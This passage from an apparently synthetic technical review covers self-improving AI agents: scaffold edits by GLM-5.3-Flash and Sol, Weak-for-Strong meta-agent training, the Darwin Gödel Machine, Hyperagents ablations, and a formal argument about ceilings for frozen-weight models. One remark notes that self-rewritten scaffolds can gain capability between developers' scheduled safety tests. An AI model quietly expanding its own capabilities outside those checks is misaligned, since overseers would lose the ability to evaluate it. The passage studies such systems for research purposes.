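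With its next edit, GLM-5.3-Flash gave the scaffold a tool for viewing images. On the 34 held-out tasks with images or video, its score rose by 16.98 points (95% interval 7.7 to 27.2). Sol, whose scaffold could already show images, gained 10.42 points by limiting how many it viewed. The weaker model gained at least as much as the stronger one here, although it had more to gain because it lacked the tool. The contrast with Luna suggests a weak editor can succeed if failures are concentrated and have one visible cause.

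Sol's greater capability did not prevent a harmful edit in the same stage. Its last edit added a rule that ended a task as soon as the agent messaged the user. The records Sol had read included no task that required more work after a message. On GAIA2's adaptability tasks, where the situation changes after the first message, Sol went from solving 8 of 20 to none.

### A small meta-agent that learns from scores

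Training can also make a weak model a good meta-agent for a stronger target. *Weak-for-Strong* trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open-weight 7-billion-parameter model, to write agents for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini. Each agent, or "workflow", is a Python function that calls the target.

The meta-agent reads a description of the task and an example workflow, writes an analysis and then a new workflow. The program runs the workflow on validation questions and returns its accuracy with examples of wrong answers. The meta-agent then tries again. Its reward for attempt i, which scored vᵢ, is:

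- 1 if vᵢ is higher than every earlier score,
- 0.5 if vᵢ is higher only than the score just before it,
- 0 otherwise.

If the example workflow scores 60 and the next three attempts score 55, 58 and 62, the rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1.

To collect training data, the researchers sampled five workflows at each step, kept all five and continued from the best. They then trained the model with reward-weighted regression, which teaches it to reproduce its own past outputs, weighting each by exp(r/τ), where r is the reward. With τ = 0.4, a workflow that set a new record counted about 12 times as much as a failed one, and one that only beat its predecessor counted about 3.5 times as much. Training took one hour of GPU time on 212 recorded trajectories, although collecting them also required calls to the target to score the workflows.

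The table shows percentage scores with GPT-4o-mini as the target. Meta Agent Search ran for 30 rounds, and the small model had 10. The small model trained on the first five benchmarks but not on GPQA or HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

| Benchmark | Step-by-step prompt | Meta Agent Search with GPT-4o | 7B model, untrained | 7B model, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 78.5 | 82.0 | 85.3 | 87.5 |
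| MMLU Pro (multi-task) | 56.6 | 58.4 | 61.0 | 64.8 |
| MBPP (programming) | 72.4 | 74.0 | 86.0 | 86.8 |
| GSM Hard (arithmetic problems) | 39.5 | 52.5 | 60.6 | 76.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 56.9 | 51.4 | 58.6 | 63.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 36.7 | 39.6 | 39.8 | 45.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 88.8 | 90.8 | 92.7 | 95.4 |
| Average | 61.3 | 64.1 | 69.1 | 74.3 |

The trained model's workflows beat the step-by-step prompt by 12.9 points on average. The untrained model's workflows already beat it by 7.8 points, so training added 5.1. Training helped most on GSM Hard (16 points), where accurate arithmetic matters and a workflow can have the target model write Python instead of calculating.

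The meta-agent gained 5.1 points without a stronger model to teach it. It learned by trial and error which workflows worked with the target model, using the target's scores against the answer key as rewards, and training stored the result in its weights. A version trained on the same data without the rewards averaged 67.7, slightly below the untrained model.

The untrained model's 7.8 points have other sources. Like GPT-4o, it had learned common methods in pretraining. It was also given examples of the target's wrong answers, whereas GPT-4o in Meta Agent Search was given only scores. The untrained model's framework also included a helper function for running code. The comparison with Meta Agent Search therefore reflects differences in both model and setup. In a fairer comparison, GPT-4o was put in the same framework as the small model, and the trained small model did better on two mathematics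 benchmarks with GPT-3.5 as the target.

In one of the small model's workflows for the multilingual math benchmark MGSM, GPT-3.5 translates each problem into English, writes several Python solutions and takes a vote among those that run, with a "math expert" prompt as a fallback. GPT-3.5 could already do each step, and the small model contributed the way they were combined. On GSM8K, which was outside the training set, GPT-3.5 scored 86.5 with the small model's workflows, compared with 38.5 with a step-by-step prompt.

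The "weak" meta-agent, Qwen2.5-Coder, is small but specializes in programming. Writing a workflow is a programming task, so the model may not have been far behind GPT-3.5 as a designer. All the benchmarks consist of short questions or programs, and the researchers warn that longer tasks may need a different method.

People designed the training and ran it once, and the resulting meta-agent did not train its successor, so this isn't self-improvement in the narrow sense. It isn't distillation from a stronger model either.

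### Who edits and who is scored in self-rewriting agents

Two systems let a coding agent rewrite its own code over many generations. Both are named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program proposed in 2003 that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the change will help. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) replaces proof with testing. It keeps an archive of agents, picks a parent, has the parent modify its own code, and scores the child on coding tasks. It adds a child to the archive only if the child compiles and can still edit code. *Hyperagents* extends this design to tasks other than coding, in a system called DGM-H.

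Three jobs recur in these systems: diagnosing failures, editing the code and attempting the benchmark. The table shows which part of each system does which job.

| System | Diagnoses failures | Edits the code | Attempts the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | a fixed step that people wrote | the coding agent | the same coding agent, after the edit |
| DGM-H | the meta agent | the meta agent, which can also edit itself | the task agent |
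| Xu's experiment | the agent | the agent | the agent |

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a diagnostic step that the agent can't edit reads earlier results and the agent's code, then writes an instruction on what to change. In DGM-H, the meta agent reads the results and decides for itself what to change. The meta agent and the task agent are parts of one editable program.

A single agent can still call different models for different jobs. In a comparison of recent systems, Xu classifies the Darwin Gödel Machine as running its editor and solver in the same scaffold but on different base models. The coding experiment in *Hyperagents* copied the Darwin Gödel Machine's model settings, so it presumably also used different models for the two roles. The coding gains reported for both systems are then of the type F(m, t).

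Such a system still meets the narrow definition of self-improvement, even if the editing model is stronger than the target, because the editor works in the scaffold that earlier rounds produced. But the definition does not depend on where the gain came from. With a strong editor m and a weaker target t, the loop can be fully recursive while most of the gain still comes from what m already knew. Showing that t improved itself would require using t as the editor too.

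When the two models differ, the search keeps whatever raises t's score, and any benefit to m's editing is a by-product. The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on the assumption that solving coding tasks and rewriting an agent take the same skills. That is reasonable for coding. A similar assumption would be unreasonable for a task such as grading mathematics, which is why *Hyperagents* makes the editing procedure editable too.

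### Freezing the editor

The Darwin Gödel Machine's score on Polyglot, a coding benchmark, rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used for the search and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the whole benchmark. After the same number of iterations, DGM-H's score rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the search tasks and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the whole benchmark.

*Hyperagents* reports the more informative experiments on two other tasks. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a paper. In robotics, it writes a reward function, the scoring rule used to train a simulated four-legged robot to move. The researchers ran the full system five times, along with versions that each lacked one part. The table gives median scores on test tasks, with 95% intervals.

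| Version | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full DGM-H | 0.710 (0.590 to 0.750) | 0.372 (0.355 to 0.436) |
| Meta agent frozen in its initial form | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.130) | 0.213 (0.180 to 0.348) |
| No archive, so each child replaces its parent | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.560) | 0.116 (0.0 to 0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.510) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with instructions people adapted to each task | 0.590 (0.570 to 0.650) | 0.348 (0.305 to 0.385) |
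| Human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

Most of the gain disappears when the meta agent is frozen. Both versions used the same models and starting program, so this is good evidence that letting the meta agent change was useful in this setup.

The size of the effect is harder to interpret. The initial agent scored 0.0 on paper review because its output lacked the required format. A coin toss would score about 0.5 if half of the papers were accepted. Much of the rise to 0.710 may therefore come from a single fix to the output format, and the frozen meta agent's score of zero may mean that it usually failed to make that fix in 100 iterations. *Hyperagents* acknowledges that part of the early improvement came from such fixes.

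The full system also did not reliably outperform the Darwin Gödel Machine with human-adapted instructions (p > 0.05 on both tasks). A well-designed fixed diagnostic step may therefore work about as well as one the system invents, though DGM-H removed the need for people to adapt that step by hand.

Significance tests on so few runs deserve caution. The researchers report p < 0.05 on a Wilcoxon signed-rank test comparing the full system with the frozen meta agent. If that test paired the five runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03, for a one-sided test and about 0.06 for a two-sided one. Reaching p < 0.05 would then require a one-sided test in which the full system outperformed the frozen meta agent in all five pairs.

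A transfer experiment tests the meta agent more directly. The researchers took evolved agents from the paper-review and robotics runs, froze their meta agents and had them write task agents for a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 iterations, they measured how much better the best new task agent was than the starting one. The original meta agent had a median gain of 0.0. Evolved meta agents from DGM-H produced a large gain, nearly all of it due to the transferred meta agent rather than the transferred task agent. Meta agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine with adapted instructions produced little gain.

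Chen and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison between an early and a late improver. The additions that the evolved meta agents carried over included a persistent memory and a record of past performance. But the starting agent again scored 0.0 because of its output format, so some of the transferred skill may be checking formats first.

### The ceiling on a frozen model

All these systems leave the target's weights unchanged, which may limit how far better scaffolds can raise its score. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) gives a formal version of this argument.

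Let V be a measure of quality that starts at V₀, and let ηₜ be the amount that round t adds on average. If V can never exceed some ceiling B, then

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀.

A system that starts at 0.40 with a ceiling of 0.70 can gain at most 0.30. It can have at most 30 rounds that each add 0.01, and its gains must eventually shrink toward zero. If every round instead adds at least some fixed amount, quality eventually passes any ceiling. This can happen only with open-ended measures of quality, because a benchmark score cannot exceed 100%.

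Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues apply this to a system with frozen weights W and a scaffold that the system can rewrite. They assume that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of changes the agent is able to make, even though W stays fixed. For example, an agent that cannot verify its repairs because a test fails at random may write a script to isolate the test, and can then verify them. They also assume that there is a best possible quality V*(W) across all scaffolds the model can construct. It follows that the system levels off at or below V*(W), and that going higher requires different weights or a different architecture.

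Based on the first assumption, they warn that a scaffold may improve without anyone testing it. Frozen weights guarantee an eventual ceiling, but progress toward it need not be steady, since each new tool may open up further gains. Developers' safety frameworks mostly schedule new tests after training events, and a scaffold can change between those events.

The algebra is sound and elementary, and the researchers checked it with the proof assistant Lean. Their experimental evidence is much weaker. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5 had four rounds to repair each of 55 software bugs. The average gain per round fell from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029 for Sonnet and from 0.097 to 0.036 to 0.033 for Haiku. The theory predicts this decline, but the way the gains were measured would produce it even without a ceiling. The agent stopped working on a bug once a repair passed, so solved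 bugs added zeros to the later averages and only the harder bugs remained.

The researchers also studied 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a company. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit (a saved set of changes), the amount of changed code declined as the session went on. The same decline appears in 9,395 programming sessions from before AI tools, so it may simply be how people and machines edit code.

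Neither dataset tests the assumptions about scaffolds. In the bug-repair experiment, the agent's tools never changed. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose a better experiment but did not run it. It would give one fixed model progressively richer scaffolds, the last of which would let the agent write and keep its own tools, and count the tasks solved at least once in many attempts with each scaffold. Kim and colleagues did something similar with scaffolds written by a stronger model. The tasks that became solvable on AppWorld give the first assumption some support where an agent can act on its surroundings.

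The second assumption is the weakest. It is trivially true if V*(W) can be 100%, because any score with a maximum has a best achievable value. It is informative only if the ceiling is lower than that and depends on the model. Offloading makes this doubtful, because the limit then depends on the programs the model can write, not the questions it can answer. A scaffold can even contain new trained parameters, such as the text classifier that Sonnet 4.6 built in the SIA experiments while every language model's weights were frozen. Nobody has measured V*(W) for any model.

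The assumption also covers only scaffolds that the frozen model can construct itself, so it has little bearing on a target model that gets help from a stronger one. On MuMA-ToM, GPT-5.4-mini did far better in GPT-5.5's scaffolds than in its own. With GPT-5.5's help, it may have done better than it ever could alone. But GPT-5.4-mini had only six tries at designing a scaffold, and a longer search might have found one as good as GPT-5.5's.
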